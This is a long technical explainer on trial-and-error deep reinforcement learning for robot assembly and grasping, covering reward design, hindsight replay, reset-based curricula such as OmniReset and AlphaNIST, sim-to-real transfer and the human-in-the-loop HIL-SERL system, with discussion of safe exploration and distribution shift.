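# Robots that learn from success and failure: trial-and-error deep learning for manipulation and flight, and its safety limits

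## How a robot learns from success and failure, and where the danger lies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that scores the results of those actions. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to choose the actions, so the program can work directly from camera images and other raw sensor readings. Engineers have used it to train robot arms to assemble parts, four-legged robots to walk over rough ground and small drones to race.

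The method's most famous results came from games and simulations, where a computer can play an enormous number of rounds and mistakes do no physical damage. Using it on robots is harder. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, give two reasons: collecting trials in the physical world is often slow or unsafe, and simulators can rarely copy that world exactly.

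### The learning loop

In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained a real robot arm to push a peg into a hole about 2 mm wider than the peg. The gripper already holds the peg at the start. Ten times a second, the system receives an observation consisting of images from two wrist cameras and the gripper's position, orientation and velocity. A neural network, called the policy, maps the observation to an action, which here is a small change in the gripper's position and orientation (at most about a centimetre of travel). The arm makes that move, and the cycle repeats. Each attempt, called an episode, lasts at most 150 steps, or 15 seconds. The arm then resets by lifting and returning to a starting position that varies by up to 2 cm in each horizontal direction and about 3 degrees of rotation, and tries again.

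The reward comes from a second network, a success classifier, which scores the camera pictures. A score above 0.85 yields a reward of 1, and anything lower yields 0. Training aims to maximize the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Johannsmeier and Narang set it to 0.97. If an episode's only reward is 1, given at the moment of success, its return is γ raised to the number of steps before that moment. Success after 22 steps, roughly the average for their trained policy, gives a return of 0.51. Success after 100 steps gives 0.05, and failure gives 0. Discounting therefore makes the return higher for faster success, although the reward contains no term for speed.

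To improve, the learner has to judge single actions as well as whole episodes. Three functions do this work, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, gives the standard definitions. For a given policy, with E standing for the average over everything chance may bring:

V(s) = E[R, starting in state s and following the policy]

Q(s, a) = E[R, starting in state s, taking action a, then following the policy]

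A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the value function, Q the action-value function or Q-function, and A the advantage. (Strictly, a state is a complete description of the world, and the robot has only its observation. In practice the networks estimate these quantities from whatever the sensors supply.)

Suppose the peg is resting on the rim, a millimetre to the left of the hole, and the current policy shifts it right three times in four and otherwise presses down. If shifting right leads to an average return of 0.36 and pressing down to 0.12, then V is ¾ × 0.36 + ¼ × 0.12 = 0.30. The advantage of shifting right is +0.06 and the advantage of pressing down is −0.18, so training makes the policy more likely to shift right in that situation and less likely to press down.

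The learner has to estimate these averages from experience. It can do so because the value of a step equals the reward at that step plus γ times the value of the next one (the Bellman equation). If the reward arrives only at the end, the first success raises the estimate for the final push. Later updates raise the estimate for the step before it, then for earlier steps, back towards the start of the episode.

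Algorithms differ in which experience they can use. An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns from episodes that the current policy produced. PPO collects a batch of data, updates the policy a few times, then discards the batch because it came from an older version of the policy. An off-policy algorithm keeps its experience in a replay buffer and learns from it many times, even if an older version of the policy or a person guiding the arm chose the actions. Johannsmeier and Narang used an off-policy algorithm and drew half of every training batch from human demonstrations and half from the robot's own practice. A simulator that runs thousands of robots at once can quickly replace discarded data, but a single physical arm that makes ten decisions a second takes far longer.

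### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward of 1 for an inserted peg and 0 for everything else is a sparse reward. A dense reward scores every step, for example by how much closer the peg gets to the hole. However, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain in *InsertAnything* that earlier rewards based on the distance between points on the peg and points at the target encourage the robot to move down before it has lined the peg up, so the peg presses on the rim.

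To fix this, they scored sideways error, twist and height separately. They multiplied the reward for height by a factor that shrinks as the sideways error grows, and cancelled it when the twist was too large. They also subtracted penalties for large or abrupt movements and added bonuses as the peg reached set depths. For a peg that is not round, someone has to choose eight weights and at least eight other constants for the finished formula.

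A sparse reward avoids most of this because it specifies the goal and leaves the method open, which matters when the designer is wrong about the best method. A robot might do best by tilting the peg and dragging its tip across the surface until it catches, but a reward for keeping the peg upright and centred would discourage that. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) argued more generally in *Hindsight Experience Replay* that building a reward by hand requires expertise in both reinforcement learning and the task, and that nobody can do it without knowing what good behaviour would look like.

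Sparse rewards can also produce better policies. In simulated pushing, sliding and lifting tasks, *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the method of Andrychowicz and colleagues, worked better with yes-or-no rewards than with shaped ones. Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) found the same in *AlphaNIST* for simulated assembly, at every scale of training they tried. But both methods also made successful examples easier to get. *Hindsight Experience Replay* relabels failed attempts, so an attempt that leaves a puck in the wrong place becomes a successful example of sending it there. *AlphaNIST* starts some episodes with the part already in the gripper or partly assembled.

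Dense rewards also differ from one another. *Event2Reward* (2026) compares learned reward models on three precise insertion tasks with real arms. After 30 minutes of training, average success was 60.0 percent with the paper's own model and 37.8 percent with the strongest rival. The potential-based shaping in *Beyond Pixels* (2026), one form of dense reward, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, a guarantee that most hand-built formulas lack.

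### The wait for the first success

A sparse reward gives a robot nothing to learn from until it succeeds once. As a crude model, suppose that inserting the peg takes 20 two-way choices, all of which must be right, and that an untrained policy gets each one right half the time. An attempt with 19 right choices scores the same as an attempt with none, and the chance of success is ½ to the power of 20, or one in 1,048,576. At 10 seconds an attempt, the first success would take an average of 121 days of continuous practice, and a 99 percent chance of at least one success would take about 559 days.

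Because the choices multiply, a modest improvement in each one changes the total enormously:

| Chance of getting each choice right | Attempts per success | Average wait at 10 seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1,050,000 | 121 days |
| 60% | about 27,400 | 3.2 days |
| 70% | about 1,250 | 3.5 hours |
| 80% | about 87 | 14 minutes |
| 90% | about 8 | 82 seconds |

Hence the importance of demonstrations. If a few recordings bring each choice to 90 percent, about one attempt in eight succeeds, and the robot has successes of its own to learn from within minutes. The operator in Johannsmeier and Narang's experiment needed about three minutes to record 20 peg insertions by guiding the arm by hand. Those recordings put successful episodes into the replay buffer before the robot had managed any itself. After training, during which the operator also stepped in to correct mistakes, the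 arm inserted the peg in all 100 test attempts. (This was a single training run with one practised operator.)

The 20-choice model both overstates and understates the difficulty. A real arm can undo a bad move, which makes success likelier than the model implies. But it also makes up to 150 choices in an episode, each in six dimensions, rather than 20 choices between two options. Standard algorithms have the same problem in experiments. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a toy task in which the learner flips one bit at a time in a row of n bits until the row matches a target. A standard off-policy algorithm solved it only for rows of up to 13 bits. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026), both PPO and soft actor-critic, a common off-policy algorithm, scored zero on a task named Unlock, which the paper's own method completed 87.67 percent of the time.

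Another way to make exploration easier is to shorten the task. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool-hanging task where random exploration rarely achieves the final insertion. A policy that imitates human recordings therefore carries the hook to the stand during the first 150 steps, and the learner practises only the remaining steps. Once the learner succeeds half the time, it takes over the whole episode.

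Even after its first success, a robot faces a problem that researchers call credit assignment. It receives the reward only at the last step, so it can't tell which earlier choices earned it. The peg may have gone in because of a careful approach or despite a clumsy one. The robot can only find out by comparing many episodes, over which actions that tend to precede success build up a positive advantage and others do not. It therefore needs a lot more practice, and many of its attempts will still fail.

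### Harm during practice, and failure in new situations

A physical robot arm can fail by pressing too hard on what it touches. Johannsmeier and Narang drove their arm towards a hard surface with a rule to stop once the contact force passed 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag. The rule ran only ten times a second, the same rate as the policy, so the force reached 22.5 newtons with their own controller and as much as 46.5 newtons with a simpler one. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, warn that excessive force can damage workpieces and tools or injure people nearby. They divide research on these dangers into safe exploration, which concerns harm while the robot is learning, and safe execution, which concerns its behaviour in use, including when conditions differ from those in training.

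A robot can do damage during training or fail in later use, and either problem can occur without the other. An arm that practises on real circuit boards may crack several sockets before it learns to insert the peg gently, then work without trouble on the same board, in the same fixture and under the same lamp. An arm trained entirely in simulation can't break anything while it learns, but it may still fail on the factory floor. If someone has measured the position of the hole slightly wrong, and the training never included such an error, the policy steers for where the hole should be and jams the peg against the rim.

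Ma and colleagues designed their system for errors of this kind by giving the policy force readings from the fingertips, so that it could find the hole by touch. This reduced the peak forces when the measured position was off. One policy, trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg, succeeded in 95.0 percent of attempts across eight real insertion tasks that were not in its training. Distribution shift therefore does not always cause failure, but the 5 percent of attempts that failed did so on real hardware.

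Solving one problem may even worsen the other. If an operator takes over every time the peg is about to jam, the board stays intact, but the policy gets no experience of getting out of a jam.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) includes safe exploration and distribution shift in a list of five problems. It sorts accidents by cause. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may have the right one but find it impractical to check often. Safe exploration and distribution shift belong to a third group, in which the objective is right but the system still does harm because it acts on too little or badly chosen experience, or because its model is too limited. Both ideas are older than the paper. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, credits safe exploration to a 2014 work by Pecka and Svoboda and distribution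 shift to a 2009 work by Quiñonero Candela and others.

The sorting has practical consequences for the peg. A yes-or-no reward pays 1 for a seated peg even if the socket cracked on the way. If the robot cracks sockets while it is learning and stops once it is skilled, the trouble lies in exploration. If it goes on cracking them after training, because force never entered the score, the objective is wrong, and more cautious practice will not cure it. (Some training methods do put an explicit limit on such damage alongside the reward.)

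Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Common exploration rules pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, and do nothing to prevent such accidents. Engineers often use a hard-coded override, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them in advance. For harder cases, Amodei and colleagues list other approaches, including practising in simulation, starting from demonstrations, and confining practice to conditions where even the worst action is recoverable. For example, a quadcopter high in the air has time to be rescued. A person can also approve risky actions, but a learning robot may take too many of them, or take them too fast, for the person to keep up.

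In distribution shift, as the paper describes it, a system trains on one distribution of situations, p₀, and then meets another, p*. The system should often perform well on p*, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask for help. Amodei and colleagues had seen speech recognizers fail the second requirement. Recognizers trained on clean recordings did very poorly on noisy ones but still reported high confidence. A peg-insertion policy like the one described here has a similar defect, since it returns a movement for any picture and has no output that means "unfamiliar". Safety checks that rely on trained networks can also fail without warning. For example, a success classifier trained under one lamp may, under another, report that the peg is seated when it is still standing on the rim.

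## Learning assembly in simulation from a yes-or-no reward

Practice in simulation is fast and breaks nothing, so researchers can train a policy there from a yes-or-no reward without demonstrations. But the first success can still take a long time. If we model a task as a series of two-way choices, each extra choice doubles the number of attempts needed, so a task with 40 choices would need about a trillion. The methods that work either learn something from failed attempts or start some attempts with the task nearly complete.

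### Hindsight experience replay

In 2017 Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated seven-jointed arm to push a box, lift a box to a point in the air, and hit a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach. The policy received the goal position as an input. At each step, the reward was 0 if the object was at the goal and −1 if it was not.

Suppose the target is 60 cm away and the arm hits the puck too softly, so it stops at 45 cm. If the puck has to come within 5 cm of a goal to count, the record of the attempt looks like this:

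| Step | Puck position | Reward if the goal is 60 cm | Reward if the goal is 45 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 20 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 36 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 45 cm | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the attempt scores no better than one in which the arm never touched the puck. Hindsight experience replay stores the attempt twice, once with that goal and once as if the goal had been 45 cm. The second copy counts as a success, and the learner can use it to work out which kind of hit sends the puck 45 cm.

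The copy is accurate because the goal affects only what the arm does, not how the puck slides. But the learning algorithm must be off-policy, since a policy aiming for 45 cm might have acted differently. Because one network handles every goal, hits that send the puck 30, 45 and 52 cm help it estimate the right hit for 60 cm before any attempt has reached that distance.

The best version made four extra copies of each step, relabelled with goals taken from places the object reached later in the same episode. It was the only version that almost mastered sliding. Without relabelling, the same algorithm solved none of the three tasks. Simple rewards for reducing the distance to the goal also failed on all three, with or without relabelling. In some of those runs, the arm learned to avoid touching the box because a clumsy push reduced its reward.

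Relabelling needs a rule that turns any outcome into a goal which that outcome satisfies. For a puck, the goal can be wherever the puck stopped. A peg has only one acceptable final position, so relabelling a peg stuck on the rim as a success would teach the arm to leave pegs on rims, which helps little with inserting them. If the reward comes from a classifier that recognizes only seated pegs, there is no goal to replace.

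Relabelling also fails when the outcome hardly ever changes. An untrained arm almost never picks up a box, so nearly every substitute goal lies on the table and the arm learns nothing about lifting. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train a lifting policy until they saved a state in which the gripper already held the box and started half of the training episodes from it. They later found that setting some of the goals on the table also worked. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out the saved state, and hindsight replay alone failed every time.

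### OmniReset: practising from every stage of the task

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, turned that saved state into a general method, which they call OmniReset. The user names the object to move, its finished position and the area in which the arm may work. The software then generates thousands of starting states of four kinds:

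- The object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is elsewhere, so the robot has to do the whole task.
- The object lies on the table and the gripper is close to one of 1,000 precomputed grasp points, open or closed.
- The gripper holds the object in mid-air.
- The object is at or near its finished position, with the gripper touching it or close to it.

To make the near-complete states, the software puts the object in its finished position and knocks it loose with small random forces. Getting a peg out of a hole is much easier than getting it in, and the robot needs to practise from the poses the peg passes through on the way out. The software discards states in which objects overlap or will not settle, and stores the rest in the graphics processors' memory. Each episode starts from a state drawn at random.

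The 20-choice model shows why this helps. If only two choices remain, an untrained policy succeeds one time in four. Suppose it learns to get each of those right nine times in ten. When it then starts with four choices remaining, it must guess the first two, so it succeeds with probability ¼ × 0.9², or about one time in five. If the start keeps moving back two choices at a time and the policy learns each new pair equally well, its chance of success when it first attempts the full task is ¼ × 0.9¹⁸, or about one in 27. A policy that always starts from the beginning has a chance of one in a million.

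The value function spreads learning backwards from the goal without a schedule. Yin and colleagues drew from all four kinds of state throughout training, but the policy learned to succeed from states near the goal first and on the full task last.

The starting states also do not dictate how the robot completes the task. In one task, the robot has to fit a drawer into a cabinet, and in many of the starting states it already holds the drawer firmly. The trained policy did not use this grasp, but instead flipped the drawer over and pushed it in. When screwing a leg into a table, the policy pressed the leg against the tabletop to get a better grip before twisting it.

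In simulation, the finished policies succeeded in 95.0 percent of attempts at inserting a peg, 93.9 percent at screwing in the leg and 89.6 percent at fitting the drawer. Training from scratch took between 8 and 24 hours on four graphics processors. Yin and colleagues gave three rival methods 100 successful demonstrations each, but these methods still did badly on the harder versions of the tasks, with objects scattered over an area of 40 by 30 cm. On the leg task, they often succeeded when started near the goal but rarely completed the whole task.

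With too few simulated robots, the policy learned to finish the task from near the goal but not to do the full task. Yin and colleagues suggest that large batches stop the policy from forgetting what it can already do while most of its other attempts fail. A narrower range of starting grasps also slowed learning and lowered success.

OmniReset gives the robot a reward of 1 for success and smaller rewards for having its gripper near the object and the object near the goal, so the reward is not purely yes-or-no. Yin and colleagues found that moderate changes to these weights made little difference, but a run without the smaller rewards would have tested more directly whether the robot needs them.

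### AlphaNIST: one policy for twenty tasks

AlphaNIST, published in October 2026, drops those extra terms. It uses a board designed by NIST, the US standards agency, with 20 assembly tasks involving pegs, rods, gears, nuts and electrical connectors, some only 4 mm across. Zhang and colleagues trained a single policy on all of them. The reward is 1 when a part comes within a millimetre of its finished position and 0 otherwise. A small penalty for fast or forceful movement encourages gentler motion but provides no information about how to do the task.

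Like OmniReset, AlphaNIST keeps a store of starting states, from loose parts to half-finished assemblies. It doesn't draw from them evenly. It uses a rule from *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), in which the weight of each starting state depends on p, the policy's recent success rate from it:

weight = ε + √(p(1 − p))

Without the small constant ε, a starting state from which the policy succeeds half the time has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0.3 at a 90 percent success rate and 0.1 at 1 percent. The robot therefore practises most from states where it succeeds about half the time. Once it has mastered the last centimetre of an insertion, those starts lose weight and practice moves to earlier ones. The constant keeps even starts that always fail in occasional use, so that the system can detect when one becomes solvable.

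The main run used about 64,000 simulated robots. At 25 decisions a second, their combined practice comes to about 65 years, which took 410 GPU-hours, or roughly a day on 16 graphics processors. The policy ended with a training success rate of 98.2 percent. (That average includes episodes that began with the part in the gripper or partly in place, so it is not the success rate from a loose part on the table.)

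Zhang and colleagues compared the shared policy with 20 separate ones, and the yes-or-no reward with a version that added dense terms for reaching the part and aligning it:

| Reward | One shared policy | Average of 20 separate policies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| With dense terms added | 17.8% | 78.3% |

The shared policy did better than the separate policies, even though it had only about a twentieth as much practice on each of the 20 tasks. The gap was widest for a 4 mm nut, a 4 mm peg and a small rod. Separate policies trained with a yes-or-no reward succeeded on these at most 0.3 percent of the time, mainly because the parts are hard to pick up. The shared policy could apparently reuse what it had learned about grasping larger parts.

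The nut results also show that dense rewards can help. A policy trained only on the nut, with the dense terms, reached 45.0 percent success. When a robot has one difficult task and no easier ones to learn from, a reward for reaching for the part can get it started. In shared training, the same dense terms greatly hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the terms reward a different kind of partial solution for each shape.

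On a fixed set of test starts, success with the yes-or-no reward rose from 38.6 percent with about 1,000 simulated robots to 78.9 percent with 4,000 and 97.4 percent with 256,000. With 256,000 robots, drawing starting states evenly instead of by the formula lowered success to 84.3 percent.

The team also trained policies to assemble several parts in one episode, in any order, with a single reward once every part was in place. Success fell from 99 percent for one part to 84 percent for ten, equivalent to about 98.3 percent per part. A ten-part episode can last 150 seconds, or 3,750 decisions, with no intermediate reward.

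Some of the behaviour looks planned. In one episode the policy fetched a USB connector from a far corner, left it close by while it assembled a rod, then came back to plug it in. Zhang and colleagues also show the gripper handling single parts. It turns a connector by pressing it against the board, and moves a small nut along its thread by tapping it on one side. After picking up a peg by the middle, it puts the peg down and grips it again near one end, which leaves enough of the peg free to go into the hole.

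### From simulation to a real arm

All of AlphaNIST's results are in simulation. Zhang and colleagues plan tests on a physical board, and point out that the policy has yet to handle perception errors, delays, and contact forces that differ from the simulator's.

Yin and colleagues did put OmniReset on a real arm. In simulation their policy received the exact position of every object, which a real robot doesn't have. They therefore recorded 80,000 simulated attempts and trained a second network to copy the policy's actions from three camera images, a process called distillation. The second network went onto the real arm without any practice there:

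| Task | Original policy, simulation | Camera policy, simulation | Camera policy, real arm | Real arm, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 95.0% | 55.5% | 85.4% (35 of 41) | 22.0% |
| Table leg | 93.9% | 43.7% | 56.4% (31 of 55) | 43.6% |
| Drawer | 89.6% | 84.0% | 15.4% (8 of 52) | 5.8% |

A network trained on 100 real demonstrations managed about 2 percent on each task, although 100 recordings is very little to set against 80,000.

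The camera policy did better on the real arm than in simulation at two of the three tasks, probably because the scoring was lenient. The real arm ran continuously, and an attempt counted as a failure only if a person had to step in, so the robot could drop the peg and try again. If it stopped moving for two seconds, a separate rule opened the gripper to free it. The figures also leave out any attempt in which the arm pushed hard enough to tear the peg's hole or the tabletop from its fixings, though these attempts matter most to anyone concerned with damage.

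The gap is widest for the drawer. The policy relies on flipping the drawer, and Yin and colleagues found that small errors in controlling the arm were enough to make the flip fail.

Even these results took a lot of preparation. The team loaded the factory calibration for their particular arm, then measured the friction and delay in its joints, which cut the typical difference between simulated and real joint angles from about 7 degrees to under 2. They varied friction, weights, lighting, textures and camera positions during training so that the real world would resemble one more variation. They trained several policies and kept the one that performed best despite random errors in its movements.

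Some of the peg policies had learned to drop the peg above the hole and pick it up again at a better angle. This worked in simulation but needed such precise timing that it tended to fail on the real arm. AlphaNIST's policy does something similar with its 8 mm peg. A yes-or-no reward makes such inventive moves possible, but they may be the first to fail on hardware because they depend most on how the simulator models contact.

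Some gaps between simulation and reality are easier to close. When Andrychowicz and colleagues moved their lifting policy to a real robot in 2017, it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre in the positions it received, it succeeded in all five. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) combined hindsight replay with random changes to the simulated physics.

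### Vedder's case for simulated practice

*The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, a November 2026 piece by the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder, argues that practice in simulation will become the standard final stage of robot training. Vedder reasons from the history of language models, which developers first trained to imitate text from the web, then to imitate carefully chosen examples. The models still produced confident guesses when they lacked an answer, and relied on their own earlier mistakes as evidence. Vedder argues that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers largely fixed this, because a model that can't abandon a false step gets the answer wrong and receives no reward.

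According to Vedder, robot models are still at the imitation stage and are unreliable for similar reasons. People can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task, so they too need trial and error. Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" in a method he calls real to (traditional) sim to real, in which engineers would copy a real scene into a conventional physics simulator, let the robot model practise there, and put the result back on the robot.

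The analogy with language models is weakest at the simulator. A language model practises mathematics with the same symbols it uses afterwards, but a robot trained in simulation learns from approximate physics and then has to deal with the real world. The approximation is good enough for some skills. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the company Figure trained a humanoid robot to walk in simulation and moved the policy to the real machine without changes, but adds that the method works less well for many other tasks. Assembly is a hard case because the outcome can depend on a slight slip or a fraction of a millimetre.

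Engineers also can't tell in advance how good a simulator has to be. *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post on a graduate course in control, argues that they can only find out by trying, and that more detail doesn't always help. It cites a driving study in which a crude model of the car did as well as a more accurate one. Vedder could therefore be right even if simulators don't model contact perfectly, but someone still has to test each task on a real robot.

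Building a simulation that captures whatever decides success takes a lot of labour, as Lorica (2026) notes in *I changed my mind about world models*. Companies are trying to automate this work. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) announced that SceniX, a firm that turns real robots and rooms into simulations, had joined World Labs. *Agentic RSR* (2026) describes an AI agent that reconstructs a scene, then writes and tests a control program in it. The agent solved 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and its programs for 8 of those 10 also worked on the real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of such agents, found that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot.

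The best evidence for Vedder's view comes from experiments that follow his order, with real data first and simulated practice afterwards. They start from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *VLaRL* (2026) adds a small network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation to correct the model's movements. Success on the real robot rose in all eight combinations of task and model, but simulation predicted the size of the gains poorly. In cup stacking, one model did far better in reality than in simulation before correction, and the corrections then added little. *VLA-Precision* (2026) reviews several methods of this kind and concludes that the gap between simulation and reality still limits their reliability.

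Simulation does worse as a replacement for real data. In *WCM* (2026), a model trained on 16,800 simulated samples could not grasp a real object in any position the researchers tried. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) averaged 35 percent success on four real tasks, with about 800 simulated demonstrations for each. *KnowDemo* (2026) started from a pretrained model and succeeded 50 to 70 percent of the time, but failed when something hid the object or the furniture was in a new place. All three systems copied simulated examples instead of learning by trial and error, so their results are better evidence about the gap between simulation and reality than about Vedder's final stage.

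His insistence on a traditional simulator is harder to defend than his order of training. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model, a network that learns from data to predict what will happen next. Average success on four real tasks rose from 43.4 to 75.1 percent. A learned model also makes errors, but nobody has to write its contact physics by hand.

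## Learning on a real arm in about two hours: the HIL-SERL system

Practice on a physical arm needs no simulator, because the real world supplies friction and contact forces. But a real arm can't run faster than real time, and most laboratories have only a few arms. Two experiments at Google show how much practice robots needed when people gave them almost no help.

### Grasping without human help

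In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), 6 to 14 robot arms made more than 800,000 attempts to pick up household and office objects over two months. People switched the system on and changed the objects in the bins, and the robots scored their own attempts. A grasp counted as a success if the fingers had not closed completely. To detect grasps of thin objects, the robot also compared photographs of the bin taken before and after it dropped whatever it held.

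A neural network learned from these attempts to predict whether a proposed movement would end in a successful grasp. The system sampled 64 random movements, kept the six with the best predictions, and sampled new ones near them. After three rounds, the arm made the best movement found. It failed in 20 percent of attempts on unfamiliar objects, compared with 35 percent for a hand-designed system. The network needed most of the data to perform this well. The failure rate at emptying a bin was 36.7 percent with roughly the first quarter of the attempts and 17.5 percent with all of them.

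*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) treated grasping as a sequence of up to 20 decisions. The reward was 1 if the robot ended the episode with an object in its raised gripper and 0 otherwise, minus 0.05 for each step to encourage speed. Seven arms made 580,000 attempts over four months, using about 800 hours of robot time. A policy trained on that data alone picked up unfamiliar objects 87 percent of the time. Another 28,000 attempts, in which the robots used the latest policy, raised this to 96 percent. The policy learned to knock over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to grip, and to take a second grip on objects that were slipping.

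The robots in both experiments succeeded early. In 2016, robots following completely random commands picked something up in 10 to 30 percent of attempts. Kalashnikov and colleagues began with a simple script that worked 15 to 30 percent of the time, and switched to the learned policy once it succeeded 50 percent of the time. Grasping something from a full bin by chance is easier than fitting a part into a narrow slot, so robots that practised precise assembly this way might never receive a reward. Months of practice also wore down the grippers, each in a slightly different way.

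### How HIL-SERL supplies the missing signal

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2024) presented HIL-SERL, a system that learned most of its assembly tasks on real arms in 1 to 2.5 hours. It extends *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, January 2024), a software package used to train arms to insert circuit-board parts, route cables and move objects between bins in 25 to 50 minutes per task. SERL learned from demonstrations and its own practice, and HIL-SERL adds a person who corrects the robot while it practises.

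One of its tasks is to push a memory card into a computer motherboard. The gripper already holds the card, but slightly too much force tilts the card between the fingers, and too little leaves it loose in the slot. Training goes as follows:

1. **A success classifier.** An operator moves the arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller whose knob steers the gripper in all directions, and presses a button when the card is in place. About five minutes of this gives 200 pictures of success and 1,000 of everything else. A network trained on them then provides the reward. The memory-card classifier was right 97 percent of the time, and the team added further examples where classifiers made mistakes.
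2. **Demonstrations.** The operator completes the task 20 to 30 times. These recordings go into a demonstration buffer and give the learner its first successes.
3. **Practice.** The policy chooses a movement ten times a second, and its experience goes into a second buffer. Every training batch takes half its data from each buffer, as in Johannsmeier and Narang's experiment.
4. **Interventions.** When the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with the SpaceMouse for a few steps, then hands control back. The operator's steps go into both buffers, and the policy's own steps go only into the second.

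The equal split keeps the robot training on successes throughout. Twenty demonstrations of at most ten seconds contain no more than 2,000 steps, while the memory-card policy practised for 32,000 steps. If all the data had been pooled, the demonstrations would have made up only about 6 percent of it by the end. The split matters most at the start, when the robot's own buffer contains almost nothing but failures.

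A skilled operator rarely jams the card against the edge of the slot, so the demonstrations contain few examples of how to free it. Interventions supply those examples, because the untrained policy jams the card often and each correction starts from a mistake the policy has just made. The correction also saves an attempt that would otherwise have ended without a reward.

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, especially early in training. The learner passes the value of a success back to the steps before it, so it can assign a high value to a mistake that the operator then fixed. The policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

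### The learning algorithm

HIL-SERL trains its networks with RLPD, short for reinforcement learning with prior data, an off-policy algorithm that Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, built from soft actor-critic. It trains a Q-function and a policy together by reducing two losses:

L_Q = E[(Q(s, a) − (r + γQ̄(s′, a′)))²]

L_π = −E[Q(s, ã) + αH(π(·|s))]

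In the first loss, s, a and r are a situation, action and reward from one of the buffers, s′ is the situation that followed, and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. Q̄ is a copy of the Q-function that changes more slowly, which steadies the target. Suppose the card is halfway into the slot and the arm pushes down. There is no reward yet, but the Q̄ value for the next situation is 0.90. With a discount factor of 0.97, the target is 0.97 × 0.90, or about 0.87. If the current Q value for the push is 0.60, training raises that value towards 0.87.

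The second loss trains the policy to choose an action, ã, with a higher Q-value. The entropy, H, measures how varied the policy's choices are, and α sets how much that variety counts. The entropy term stops the policy from settling on one movement too early.

The weak point is that a Q-function returns a value for any action, including those that neither the robot nor the operator has tried. If it guesses too high, the policy moves towards that action, and the guess also enters the targets for earlier steps. The estimates can then climb without limit. Ball and colleagues prevent this with layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a fixed overall size. If ψ stands for the rescaled numbers and w for the weights of the final layer, then

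|Q(s, a)| = |w · relu(ψ(s, a))| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖ψ(s, a)‖ ≤ ‖w‖

(Relu replaces negative numbers with zero, so it can't make ψ larger.) The limit holds for every action, so an untried movement can't appear vastly better than the ones in the data. The policy may still try that movement, though methods that penalize any departure from the recordings would make this less likely.

RLPD also updates its networks several times for each step the robot takes. This helps the robot learn more from slow physical practice, but the networks can fit the few available examples too closely. Ball and colleagues reduce that risk by training a group of Q-functions. On some standard simulated benchmarks, their method did 2.5 times as well as the best earlier results.

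HIL-SERL adds an image-processing network already trained on ordinary photographs, so the robot doesn't have to learn to see from scratch. It also adds a separate Q-function that decides whether to open, close or hold the gripper, with a small penalty for unnecessary gripper use. Finally, it gives the policy the gripper's position relative to where the episode began, which allows the policy to follow a slot that has moved.

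### What the robots learned

Luo and colleagues tested most policies in 100 attempts from varied starting positions. HIL-SERL succeeded every time on all 12 individual tasks. (Even a perfect score in 100 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent.) The main comparison is with HG-DAgger, an imitation method that also learns from corrections but simply copies what the person did. It received the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions:

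| Task | HIL-SERL training | Imitation success | Imitation time per task | HIL-SERL time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fit solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Pick up and insert USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clip cable | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 h | 77% | 6.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 h | 79% | 5.0 s | 2.4 s |
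| Shelf, top panel | 1 h | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Car dashboard (two arms) | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
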